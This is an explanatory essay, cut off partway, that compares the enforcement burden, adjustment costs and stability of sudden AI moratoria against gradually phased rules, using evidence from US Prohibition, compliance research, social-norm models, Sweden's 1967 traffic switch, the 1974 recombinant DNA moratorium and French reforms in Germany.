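# Sudden halts and gradual rules for AI: which are harder to enforce?

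## What is being compared: sudden and gradual rules, and the work of enforcing them

A government can restrain a technology abruptly or gradually. An abrupt intervention, such as an immediate halt, a moratorium (a temporary ban) or a seizure, demands a large change in behaviour with little or no notice. A gradual intervention reaches its full strictness in announced steps or after a long transition period. Governments have tried both on many goods, including alcohol, firearms and refrigerants, and people now argue over which suits artificial intelligence (AI).

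The common view that sudden measures need more enforcement, cost more and cause more instability than gradual ones combines three claims, and each can be true without the others. A sudden ban might need little enforcement but ruin the firms that obey it, or it might run smoothly for a few years until voters reject it. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington research institute, applies much of this view to AI. It appeared after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop building their largest systems for six months, and it warned that a government moratorium would be challenged in court immediately, could not be enforced effectively and would delay the technology's benefits.

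### Enforcement burden, adjustment cost and instability

Enforcement burden is the resources the authority needs to make people follow a rule. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, define public enforcement as the use of public agents (inspectors, tax auditors, police, prosecutors) to detect and sanction people who break legal rules. So the burden includes finding, judging and punishing breaches. It also includes defending the rule against court challenges, and continuing all this work year after year.

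Adjustment cost is what the rule costs those who must change their behaviour, and those who depend on them, even if everyone obeys. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who assess new EU laws, makes much the same distinction between enforcement and adjustment costs. It lists monitoring, inspections, adjudication and litigation as enforcement costs, and the investments and expenses of complying with a rule as adjustment costs. It also separates one-off costs from recurrent ones, which matters here because a sudden rule could easily concentrate costs in its first months without costing more over ten years.

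Instability covers evasion, backlash, reversal of the rule and any wider disorder that follows an intervention. Evasion makes the enforcement burden hard to measure, since an authority can always keep its spending down by letting people break the rule. A fair comparison would measure the burden of enforcing a sudden rule and a gradual one at the same level of compliance. Historical records almost never allow that direct comparison.

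### Notice, size of step and stringency

A rule can be abrupt in two separate ways. It can give little notice, meaning little time between its announcement and the date it takes effect, or it can require a large change in behaviour on a single date. For example, a legislature can give ten years' notice of a total ban that takes full effect on one day, while a regulator can tighten a limit by one per cent with no warning.

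A rule's stringency, meaning how much behaviour it forbids once fully in force, is separate from how fast it takes effect. Rules also differ in scope (whom and what they cover), in duration, and in how easily a government can undo them. If a six-month halt binding five companies proved easier to police than a permanent ban phased in over a decade for a whole population, we would learn very little about the effect of speed, because the two rules also differ in nearly everything else.

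Lawyers and economists study the timing of new laws under the name "legal transitions". According to *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen, 2010), the field covers how long after its announcement a new law should take effect, and whether people caught out by it deserve relief. Relief might mean phasing the law in, or grandfathering, which exempts people, products or activities that were lawful before the change. Hasen, who criticises this work, reports that its leading scholars (Michael Graetz, Louis Kaplow and Daniel Shaviro) generally favour immediate effect and no relief. They reason that investors who expect to bear the loss will weigh the chance of a new law before they build or buy, as they weigh any other risk, whereas a promise of relief gives them less reason to do so.

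Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, replies that this holds for taxes and for strict liability, where a party pays for the harm it causes, but not for regulatory standards. His example is a factory that installed a lawful smoke scrubber five years ago and now faces a rule requiring a better one. The factory must pay the full price of the new scrubber, while the public gains only the improvement over the old one.

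In Shavell's illustration, a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $500,000 harm from 10 to 8 per cent. It prevents 2 per cent × $500,000 = $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. His example can be extended to a case where an older device already lowers the chance to 8.1 per cent. Replacing that device would still cost $1,000 but would prevent only 0.1 per cent × $500,000 = $500 of expected harm. A law that allowed the old device to wear out first would avoid this waste. The argument applies only to durable things, among which Shavell includes training and established procedures as well as equipment. Where compliance depends on continuing effort, such as how often someone inspects a tank for leaks, he sees no reason to relax the law because of past behaviour.

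Shavell (2014) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* that firms can rarely insure against new laws, because a new law hits so many of them together, and that without insurance smaller changes are generally better. In his model, though, a smaller change also means a laxer final standard, so the result is at least partly about stringency. The arguments on both sides concern adjustment costs and investors' incentives, and none of them establishes that a sudden rule takes more policing.

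### What US Prohibition can and cannot show

People often cite national Prohibition, the United States' ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink from 1920 to 1933, as an example of policing. The ban had been coming for a long time. *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a history of the ban as a public health measure, traces the hostility to alcohol behind it to a century of temperance campaigning and a run of successful state referenda. But *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*, a timeline from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, says the policy turned millions of otherwise law-abiding people into criminals "virtually overnight".

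The fullest contemporary account is the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, or Wickersham Commission. According to the report, Congress heard during its debate on the Eighteenth Amendment that twenty-six states already had prohibition laws and that more than 60 per cent of Americans lived under them. Federal wartime measures stopped the distilling of spirits for drink in 1917 and the sale of all liquor after 30 June 1919. The states completed ratification in January 1919, and the amendment delayed the ban by one year.

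So brewers and drinkers had ample notice, but the enforcers had much less. The Volstead Act assigned the work of enforcement and set the limit at half of one per cent alcohol. Congress passed it only in October 1919, less than three months before the ban began. The Wickersham Commission complained that this left no time to choose staff carefully or to organise a force. A rule can therefore give the public ample notice and still leave the authority little time to prepare.

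The commission's figures give some idea of what followed. The spending column includes the narcotics service, which accounts for about a tenth of the total, but leaves out the Customs Bureau and the Coast Guard, which both did a good deal of the enforcement. The year to June 1920 covers less than six months of the national ban.

| Year to 30 June | Federal spending ($ million) | Enforcement staff | Annual staff turnover |
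|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.0 | 1,512 | 16% |
| 1921 | 7.0 | 1,372 | 96% |
| 1923 | 9.0 | 2,012 | 48% |
| 1926 | 11.0 | 2,150 | 50% |
| 1930 | 14.9 | 2,836 | 23% |

Federal convictions under the Volstead Act rose from 17,962 in fiscal 1921 to 37,018 in fiscal 1926. Most of the courts' work was judging ordinary breaches, not challenges to the ban's validity, since the Supreme Court upheld the amendment in June 1920, within five months of its taking effect. The Federal Judicial Center calculates that Volstead Act cases made up nearly two-thirds of all federal criminal cases between 1921 and 1933, and that new criminal cases averaged 75,400 a year, against 17,269 before the war. Prosecutors coped by bargaining, and by 1930 more than eight in nine liquor convictions came from guilty pleas, usually for light penalties. Some local courts gave up almost entirely. In St Louis in 1926, prosecutors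 brought 670 liquor cases and secured 486 guilty pleas and verdicts, but the authorities carried out only 30 sentences.

Nobody could count illegal drinks, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of the ban, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Later studies raise doubts about whether the ban caused the fall. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans barely changed deaths from liver cirrhosis, though federal measures before 1920 may have contributed to an earlier decline. If they did,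 part of the improvement came during the gradual approach to the ban.

The record suggests that suddenness was not the main difficulty in enforcing Prohibition, because the trouble mostly grew over time instead of peaking early and easing as drinkers, sellers and police adjusted. The Wickersham Commission found that violations were cautious, small in volume and fairly easy to handle until about 1921, and that enforcement became much harder afterwards. Some of the early calm may even have come from the long notice before the ban. The Volstead Act allowed households to keep liquor they already owned, a limited form of grandfathering, and those who could afford it filled their cellars before the deadline. Such stockpiling is an anticipation effect, meaning behaviour that a coming rule provokes before it applies.

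Rising evasion over a decade looks more like the result of stringency than of speed. The amendment went further than many of the earlier state laws, some of which had let people obtain limited amounts of alcohol. Many voters had wanted to close the saloons but not to impose total abstinence, and the commission describes how their passive support turned into open hostility. Its best-known complaint, that the law tried to "make a whole people at one stroke into enforced total abstainers", is about both speed and stringency. Phasing in the same requirement more slowly would not have made it less strict in the end.

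The sudden start may still explain some of the trouble. The commission believed that enforcement began badly and never fully recovered. Hastily recruited agents brought weak cases and lost the trust of judges, while bootleggers got organised. A better prepared force might have prevented some of that, and the 96 per cent turnover in fiscal 1921 is consistent with this. But it is hard to blame the sudden start for the later problems. The government gave even its key agents no special training until 1927, seven years after enforcement began, and when it examined the force that year, 59 per cent of those who sat the test failed.

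Differences between places do not settle the matter either. Enforcement worked best in rural parts of states with long-established dry laws, as a believer in gradual change would predict, but those were also the places where most people wanted the law. Kansas had been dry for decades, yet its chief cities still had a steady illegal trade. According to the commission, narcotics offered smugglers enormous profits and were easier to hide than liquor, yet caused less difficulty because the public firmly supported the ban. This is a point about legitimacy, people's belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and ought to be obeyed, which theories of compliance treat as a separate cause of obedience.

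### What there is to police in AI

Prohibition also covered a country of some 120 million people, many of whom could make alcohol at home, and nearly 19,000 miles of land and water borders. In the mid-1920s the official in charge found 280 men patrolling the Canadian and Mexican borders. Whether AI rules would be similarly hard to enforce depends on which part of the technology they target.

Developers train a modern AI model by running vast quantities of data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model, meaning use it for new tasks, and the weights are no harder to copy than any other large file. Training and running both use AI chips, which are processors designed for this kind of calculation. For the largest models, companies install many thousands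 of these chips in data centres, industrial buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Few organisations can afford this, so frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from a small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China.

The Brookings commentary was much less hopeful about detection. It argued that a breach would be nearly impossible to find without a whistleblower, because data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to obtain and have endless lawful uses. The government would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and would have no easy way of knowing which organizations the rule should cover. This is a serious objection to policing AI training in general, but a weaker one at the frontier, where the equipment is scarce and bulky. It has almost nothing to do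 with suddenness. A limit that tightened over five years would need the same list of firms and the same means of detection. It would also have to specify how large a system must be before the rule applies, a question the commentary raised.

A common approach is to set a compute threshold, a legal limit or trigger based on how much computation is used to train a model. A high threshold leaves the authority with only a handful of companies to watch, while a low one adds universities and small firms. But a ban on running model weights that have already spread would have to reach everyone with a copy, whether the ban took effect overnight or was phased in over ten years.

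## Why people and companies comply, and how the speed of a rule could matter

An authority cannot watch everyone who owns a liquor still or a copy of a file, so most rules last only if most people obey them when no one is watching. Social scientists give three main reasons why people obey: they fear punishment, they accept the authority's right to make the rule, and they expect others to obey it too. How quickly a rule takes effect could affect all three, though not always in the same direction.

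### Fear, legitimacy and the behaviour of others

*Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, sets out the theory that people obey the law out of fear of punishment. It treats breaking the law as a gamble. If p is the chance of punishment and f is the size of the penalty, the expected penalty is p × f, and someone indifferent to risk will break the law whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. A company with that attitude to risk that could make $10 million from a breach, but might be fined $50 million, will obey as long as it puts the chance of having to pay above 20 per cent.

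The psychologist Tom Tyler (2009) reports in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* that people respond much more to the likelihood of punishment (p) than to its severity (f). A legislature can raise p × f at almost no cost by doubling a fine, but raising p takes inspectors and prosecutors. The authority therefore has to pay for surveillance, which costs more because offenders hide what they do. Tyler adds that most studies find the effect of deterrence to be small or too weak to detect reliably, although he is not a neutral judge, since he is the best-known advocate of a rival theory.

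A sudden rule could lower p in two ways. It may catch the enforcers unprepared, as the Volstead Act did. It may also create more offenders than they can handle. Suppose an agency can investigate 100 cases a year. If 200 people break the rule, each faces a 50 per cent chance of investigation, but if 2,000 do, the chance drops to 5 per cent. A rule that tightens in steps might keep the number of offenders low enough at each stage to keep the threat of investigation credible.

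Tyler's theory is that people mostly obey because they think they ought to. An authority that people regard as legitimate doesn't need to back every rule with a threat or reward, so legitimacy would directly reduce the enforcement burden and free resources for other things. Regarding an authority as legitimate is different from agreeing with its rules. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's retrospective essay on his research, lists drinking, drug use, software copying and parking as areas where parts of the American public see nothing morally wrong with breaking the law. People who think a rule is mistaken may still obey it because they respect whoever made it, but the authority is then relying on that respect alone.

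The political scientist Margaret Levi studied taxes and military service, where obeying demands a lot of people and the state cannot pursue everyone who refuses. She called what she found quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxpayers choose to pay, but they know that the state can punish those who refuse. Their willingness depends on believing that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers pay too. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) argues that a legitimate government can expect more of this compliance. Punishment still matters because it reassures willing taxpayers that they are not paying while everyone else cheats.

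### How strong the evidence on legitimacy is

Tyler's best-known evidence comes from a study in Chicago. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of the book Tyler based on it, describes the design. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. This allowed Tyler to check whether people who had lost respect for the police and courts had also become less law-abiding. He had fewer people to work with for questions about personal experience, since only 652 in the first round and 291 in the second had dealt with the police or courts over something in which they had a stake.

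Tyler concluded that people decide whether to obey mainly on the basis of their own morality and their sense of legitimacy, and that legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure, including a chance to put one's case. Hamilton found this largely persuasive but warned that other statistical models might fit the same data. The repeat interviews were the most useful for working out causes, but their results came from the smallest samples and most needed replication.

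Many surveys have since found the same association, but it is weak. Across 55 samples with about 72,000 people, the average correlation between legitimacy and compliance is 0.14, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Differences in legitimacy therefore account for about 2 per cent of the differences in compliance (0.14 squared). The correlation is higher in the seven samples that followed people over time, at about 0.22, or 0.19 after correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished.

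Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, doubt that even this association is causal. They see no good evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly leads them to see the police as more legitimate and therefore to obey the law. They also argue that people form their view of the law over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so a few polite encounters with officers are unlikely to change it much.

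Experiments published since then give a mixed answer. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, chose 40 high-crime streets in each of three American cities and randomly assigned half to officers with 40 hours of training in fair and respectful treatment. Over nine months the trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests than the comparison officers, and recorded crime on their streets was 14 per cent lower relative to the other streets. Residents' calls to report crime did not fall significantly. Residents also did not come to see the police as more legitimate, which fits poorly with Tyler's theory that this change in belief produces the change in behaviour. Weisburd and colleagues point out that untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the same streets, which may have hidden an effect.

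*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review of police training that shows a similar pattern. Across eight evaluations, people who met officers trained in fair treatment had 1.62 times the odds of complying and cooperating. The estimate for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but too uncertain to rule out chance. Fair treatment therefore probably helps with compliance, but it is unclear how.

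None of this research varied the speed of a rule, but it suggests one way speed could matter. A government that imposes a halt overnight has little time to hear objections, and people see being heard as part of fair procedure. But this problem comes from hurried law-making, and a legislature can avoid it by debating for years and then changing the rule in a day. If Nagin and Telep are right that people's views of authority build up over a lifetime, a trusted government could probably introduce a sudden rule successfully, while a distrusted one could not gain much legitimacy from a two-year consultation.

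Their scepticism is limited to violence and theft, where they think the law already has lasting legitimacy whatever the police do. A new restriction on something that was lawful last year lacks that legitimacy, so how a government introduces it may matter more. Good procedure has limits, though. Hamilton doubted that free speech about potatoes would satisfy citizens who had too few potatoes, and people might likewise be dissatisfied with a halt that ruins their livelihoods, however fairly a government arrived at it.

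### Companies and the pyramid of sanctions

Most of this evidence is about individuals and the police. A company itself has no sense of obligation, although its managers and engineers do. It can employ lawyers to estimate p and f, and it deals with the same regulator year after year, which gives both sides a reputation to protect.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built their theory of regulation on repeated contact between regulators and companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992) they argue that companies have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes every breach will turn cooperative managers hostile, while one that only persuades will let cynical managers take advantage. They propose a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company keeps refusing to comply, the regulator moves up through a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension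 of the company's licence, and finally revokes the licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases stay near the base because everyone knows that the harsher sanctions exist.

The intermediate levels help make a regulator's threats credible. A regulator whose only penalty is to close a company down may find it politically impossible to use, especially if many jobs or public services depend on the company, and the company will know this. In Becker's formula, the size of the penalty (f) is then enormous, but the probability of punishment (p) is close to zero.

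Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid describes how quickly punishment escalates, not how quickly a rule tightens. A regulator can order an immediate halt and still respond to the first breach with a telephone call. But working up the pyramid takes several rounds of contact, during which the regulator has to tolerate some disobedience. That is reasonable for late paperwork but much less so where a single breach could do permanent damage, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model and cannot get them back. A phased rule has an advantage here because the regulator and the company can go through their early disputes while the requirements are still mild.

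### Why one large step could fail where several small ones succeed

The strongest theoretical argument for gradual tightening is based on what people expect of one another. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) built a mathematical model in which the authority observes little directly and relies on people to report their partners. The model helps separate the effect of speed from that of stringency because it compares sudden and gradual routes to the same final law.

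Each person in the model has a type, written θ (theta), between 0 and 1. It stands for how much of some harmful behaviour that person would like to engage in, such as evading tax or cutting corners on product safety. Each person chooses a level of behaviour, b, and then meets a partner at random, much as two firms might go into business together. A mismatch between partners hurts both, since a firm that declares all its sales is an awkward partner for one that hides half of them. Leaving out fines and harm to the public, a person's loss is:

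a × (b − θ)² + (1 − a) × (b − partner's b)²

In the loss, a is the weight on departing from one's own preference and 1 − a is the weight on the mismatch cost, so a low a means strong pressure to behave like other people. With no law in force, the best choice is b = aθ + (1 − a) × the average type.

Suppose types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5, and a = 0.1. Then b = 0.1θ + 0.45. People's preferences range from 0 to 1, but their behaviour ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55, because each person is mostly trying to fit in.

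A law in this model is a cap, L, on behaviour. The authority catches an offender by itself only some of the time. Otherwise it relies on the offender's partner to report the breach, and then it forces the offender down to L and collects a fine. Only people who obey the law can report, because an investigation would expose anyone else's own breaches. They have good reason to report, since it brings their partner's behaviour closer to their own and reduces their mismatch cost.

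The chance of punishment depends on how many other people obey. In a law-abiding population, an offender is almost certain to meet someone who will report them, but where offending is common, offenders often meet each other and get away with it. Unless the fine is large, the same law can lead to either full compliance or lasting evasion. Acemoglu and Jackson distinguish this effect from the overloading of police and courts, which can also cause crime to lead to more crime.

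When the model covers changes in the law, each generation meets the ones before and after it. People choose their behaviour once, when young, and remain subject to the law in force at that time, even if the cap later falls. This changes the older partner's incentive to report. An older person who lawfully behaves at 0.50 may prefer a young partner who breaks the new law at 0.50 to one whom the authority has pushed down to 0.30.

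The table compares this choice under a sudden cap of 0.30 and under a first step to 0.52, for the population described above. It leaves out the small benefit a reporter gets from reducing harm to the public, and assumes that the authority catches 2 per cent of offenders without help. The fine is in the model's units of loss, where 1 is the loss from being as far as possible from both one's own preference and one's partner.

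| | Sudden cap of 0.30 | First step to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Young people who would exceed the cap if they ignored it | 100% | 30% |
| Largest gap between partners if nobody reports | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gap between partners after a report | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Older partners who gain from reporting any breach | None | At least 70% |
| Fine that would make every young person obey | About 3.1 | About 0.002 |

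Under the sudden cap, a report always leaves the two partners further apart, so nobody gains from making one. The young can foresee this and ignore the law. Under the first step of the gradual cap, the 70 per cent of older people who are at or below 0.52 gain from reporting a partner above it. Obeying is also easy, because even the keenest offender wanted only 0.55. A tiny fine is then enough, whereas the sudden cap would need a fine more than a thousand times larger.

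This arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but does not prove what happens in later generations, which Acemoglu and Jackson cover in their Proposition 8. The proposition starts from a law too loose to affect anyone and ends with a strict cap below (1 − a) × the average type − a, which here is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. If the government imposes the strict cap suddenly and without warning, everyone in the next generation breaks it. Those offenders cannot report the generation that follows, so although some people begin to obey, the population settles into the state with the most lawbreaking that the cap allows. If the government instead lowers the cap through a suitable series of steps, every generation obeys the law in force when it is young, and the population ends in full compliance with the same cap.

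The proposition guarantees that such a series exists, but it may be long. In the example, the first step lowers average behaviour only from 0.500 to about 0.496. A government facing an urgent danger might well prefer patchy compliance with a strict rule this year to perfect compliance in several decades.

The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- **People look backwards.** When choosing how to behave, they care only about matching the generation before them. If they also cared about the next generation, a believable promise that everyone was about to change might be enough to make them change.
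- **Public enforcement is weak.** The proposition covers only cases where the authority rarely catches anyone unaided and the fine is too small to rule out lasting evasion.
- **The pressure to match others is strong.** The proof needs a to be below some limit, which Acemoglu and Jackson do not calculate, so even the value of 0.1 used above may be too high.

Because people in this version of the model look only at the past, ten years' notice of the same single cut would make no difference; only the size of the step matters. The model therefore supports phasing a rule in, but not announcing a full ban years ahead and then enforcing it on one day.

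Acemoglu and Jackson note that the government can help make a sudden rule work by paying people to report breaches or offering an amnesty to offenders who come forward. They add that rewards can produce reports even where a sudden cap would otherwise have stopped them. A regulator needs reports less when it can see a breach for itself, as it might with a very large data centre. Reporting is least useful where offenders can choose each other as partners, as smugglers do.

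Surprisingly, grandfathering does not cause the sudden cap's problems. Without it, the cap would do even worse, because the whole older generation would become offenders who could not report anyone.

Writing for the policy website VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate their argument with duelling and smoking. Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France in 1626, and he and his successor even executed officers who took part. Yet French officers fought more than 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, which ended in 1715, partly because the only witnesses were people who approved of duelling. Smoking bans, by contrast, spread gradually from restaurants, cinemas and bars to offices, and attitudes changed as they did. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because duelling was a matter of honour among armed aristocrats while smoking is a health risk that annoys bystanders,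 and nobody knows whether a gradual ban on duels would have worked better. Their academic paper also mentions federal civil rights law in the American South, which went against local norms but changed them because the government enforced it strongly.

More generally, they caution that the model leaves out politics, and that radical reform may work because it breaks the power of those who would otherwise block change. Other research by Acemoglu and colleagues makes this argument using the reforms that French armies brought to occupied Germany.

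### Reluctant enforcers and cautious partners

Acemoglu and Jackson treat the authority as willing to punish whenever it learns of a breach. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, questioned that assumption in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). Police, prosecutors, judges and jurors mostly share their society's norms. When a law condemns conduct much more harshly than they do, officers don't arrest, prosecutors drop charges and juries acquit. The public sees offenders go unpunished and concludes that the conduct cannot be so bad, which strengthens the norm that the law was meant to weaken.

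Kahan argues that a milder law avoids this trap. Enforcers feel some duty to apply the law as it stands, so they will enforce one that is only slightly harsher than their own views. Regular enforcement then shifts opinion, and the legislature can make the law a little stricter. His examples include drunk driving, domestic violence and date rape. Prohibition, with its light penalties and neglected sentences, seems to fit too.

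Kahan's argument is about how severe a law is relative to opinion, so it is partly about stringency. A rule that stays harsh could face the same resistance in its tenth year as in its first. Speed matters only because opinion can change between steps. Kahan's enforcers are also ordinary people dealing with ordinary offenders, but a specialist agency that supervises five companies may have no sympathy for them, or too much if its staff used to work there.

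Maoliang Ye, Sam Asher, Lorenzo Casaburi and Plamen Nikolov tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment, *One Step at a Time*. In each round, every member of a small group chose whether to contribute a fixed stake. Members gained only if everyone contributed, and if anyone refused, those who had contributed lost out. Some groups faced a high stake from the start, some began with a low stake and jumped to the high one after a few rounds, and others climbed to it gradually.

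The groups whose stake rose gradually cooperated best once it was high. They did better even than the groups that had practised at a low stake and then jumped to a high one, so starting low was not enough, and the size of the steps mattered too. Gradual increases probably worked better because each small success gave members reason to trust one another with slightly more. The experiment had no authority or punishment, so it is good evidence about expectations but a poor guide to an industry with a regulator, rival companies and billions of dollars at stake.

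### When a sudden rule has the advantage

Gradual rules give people time, which they can use to do more of an activity before it is restricted, as drinkers did when they stocked up before Prohibition. The size of this effect depends on how much notice people get, how easily they can bring the activity forward and how long its products last.

Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of a harmful chemical a year and could make 150 at full capacity. An immediate ban stops production. With two years' notice, the factory can make 300 tonnes before the deadline, 100 more than it would have made without a ban coming, and its customers can store the surplus and carry on as usual for a year after the ban begins. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called a version of this problem the "green paradox": owners of oil and coal who expect climate policy to tighten sell their reserves faster. A developer with a year's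 notice of a limit on AI training might similarly rush to finish its largest training run.

Notice also lets people prepare to obey, by training staff or by buying cleaner equipment as the old equipment wears out, as in Shavell's scrubber example. Whether notice helps or harms depends on what people can do before the deadline. A long transition could defeat much of a rule's purpose if the rule covers a chemical that users can store for years, or a model that a developer can train once and run indefinitely. A long transition is far less dangerous for something like factory noise, which nobody can stockpile.

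A long transition also gives opponents time to organise. Companies that will lose from the final steps still earn money during the early ones, which they can spend on lobbying, and they can ask for a delay each time the rules are due to tighten. A sudden ban cuts off that income but gives the companies a strong reason to sue, so the government may face an immediate lawsuit instead of years of lobbying. A transition may also create allies, because firms that invest in complying early will want the law to bind their slower competitors. We cannot tell from theory which of these effects is larger.

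For some rules, a partial change is worse than either the old rule or the new one. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours on the Scandinavian mainland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters wanted to keep to the left, but in 1963 parliament decided on the change anyway. At five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967, after officials had cleared most private traffic from the roads, the whole country moved to the right. Switching lorries first and cars a month later would have put oncoming vehicles on the same side of the road.

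Sweden's switch to driving on the right required a complete change of behaviour on a single date, but drivers had four years' notice. Although most voters had opposed the switch, it needed very little policing afterwards, because a driver who expects everyone else to be on the right has a strong reason to drive there too. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, the disadvantage of acting differently from others keeps people attached to their old behaviour. In Sweden the same disadvantage pushed drivers into the new behaviour, since they could all change on the same morning and no older generation stayed on the left.

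Most restraints on technology lack this property. Drivers did not care much which side of the road they used as long as everyone used the same one, but a company that keeps going while its rivals stop may gain a great deal. A common date can still reassure companies that would stop if they were sure the others would, but it does not deter those that would rather cheat.

### A halt that scientists imposed on themselves

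Biologists once faced a similar temptation and mostly resisted it. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to immediately postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

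The letter had no legal force, and no inspectors visited laboratories. Many scientists disliked the request and some thought the dangers exaggerated, yet Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium. He had organised it, though, and nobody was looking hard for breaches. Still, this abrupt halt took almost no effort to enforce, which is hard to reconcile with the view that sudden measures always need more policing.

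Legitimacy probably explains more of this compliance than fear of legal punishment, which can explain very little because there was no penalty. The people asking for the halt were leaders in the field who were giving up experiments of their own, and Berg had already postponed one of his after colleagues raised concerns. It must also have helped that scientists expected others to comply. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members knew one another. A scientist who carried on in secret would have gained little, because credit comes from publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

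The halt was also easy to accept for reasons unrelated to its speed. It covered only some experiments, and people expected it to be short. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

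There was also very little money at stake. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, opened in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Frontier AI also has few developers, and their researchers often know one another. But the developers are companies with investors and paying customers, and they can profit from a new model without publishing how they made it.

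## Replacing a regime at once or in stages: French-occupied Germany, Eastern Europe and Iraq

The moratorium on recombinant DNA affected a few laboratories. Governments have sometimes changed far more at once, including who may own land, how firms set prices and who may work for the state. Economists have studied the parts of Germany that French armies reformed after 1792, and Eastern Europe after communism, to see whether sudden reform can break its opponents' power. Critics of sudden reform often point to Iraq in 2003.

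### French reforms in Germany

In 1780s Germany, nobles collected dues from peasants and often paid no tax. In the towns, guilds decided who could practise a trade, and in Cologne and Aachen they delayed the use of new spinning and weaving machines. The French had firm control of the Rhineland by 1795, and by 1798 they had abolished its guilds and the nobles' feudal rights. Napoleon later created satellite states further east and gave them a civil code that made people equal before the law.

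*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) compared 19 German territories. The French had ruled eight of them, directly or through a satellite state, for between 3 and 19 years. The study used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 as a proxy for prosperity. The French chose which territories to occupy for military and ideological reasons, not because they expected them to industrialise, so the occupation worked a little like an experiment.

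The estimates control for lasting differences between territories and for changes common to all of them. West of the river Elbe, each year of French rule was associated with urbanisation 0.16 percentage points lower in 1850, but 0.40 points higher in 1875 and 0.63 points higher in 1900. For a territory that the French had ruled for 19 years, the 1900 figure implies a lead of about 12 points (19 × 0.63). The estimates are imprecise. Together, the three are close to the usual standard of statistical significance when larger territories are given more weight, but far from it when all territories are weighted equally.

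A territory might also reform because it is already prospering, so the study used a second method. It gave each territory a reform index, which was the average number of years that four reforms had been in force: a civil code and the abolition of serfdom, feudal landholding and the guilds. Acemoglu and Cantoni used French rule to predict the index, then used the predicted index to explain urbanisation. Each extra point on the index went with about 0.29 points more urbanisation.

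Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) suggest that the reforms may have worked because they were so radical. The French changed many things together and weakened the old elites too much for them to restore the old order fully. An earlier version of the paper (2009) said more firmly that the French had destroyed the power of those opposed to economic change. In the Rhineland, which mostly went to Prussia in 1815, a new elite that had gained from the French codes successfully defended them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and undid most of the reforms. But the French had held those three territories for only three to six years, so the difference could be due to how long the new rules lasted and who had come to depend on them. Acemoglu and colleagues admit in the 2011 paper that they have no evidence for their explanation.

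Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject the whole account. They drop serfdom from the index because it had largely disappeared before the French arrived, and they change 31 of the 57 remaining dates. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a reform. The original study often dated the civil code to 1900, when Germany adopted a common one. Kopsidis and Bromley instead count earlier decrees and constitutions that established the rule of law. Their dates seem better for explaining growth that began around 1850, and using them almost removes the gap between occupied and unoccupied territories.

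| Average reform index in 1850 | Original study | Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied territories | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

They also doubt that Napoleon broke the power of the old elites. He needed the support of German nobles, who used his code to redefine their feudal privileges as ordinary private property. In the south-west, much of the feudal system survived until the revolution of 1848.

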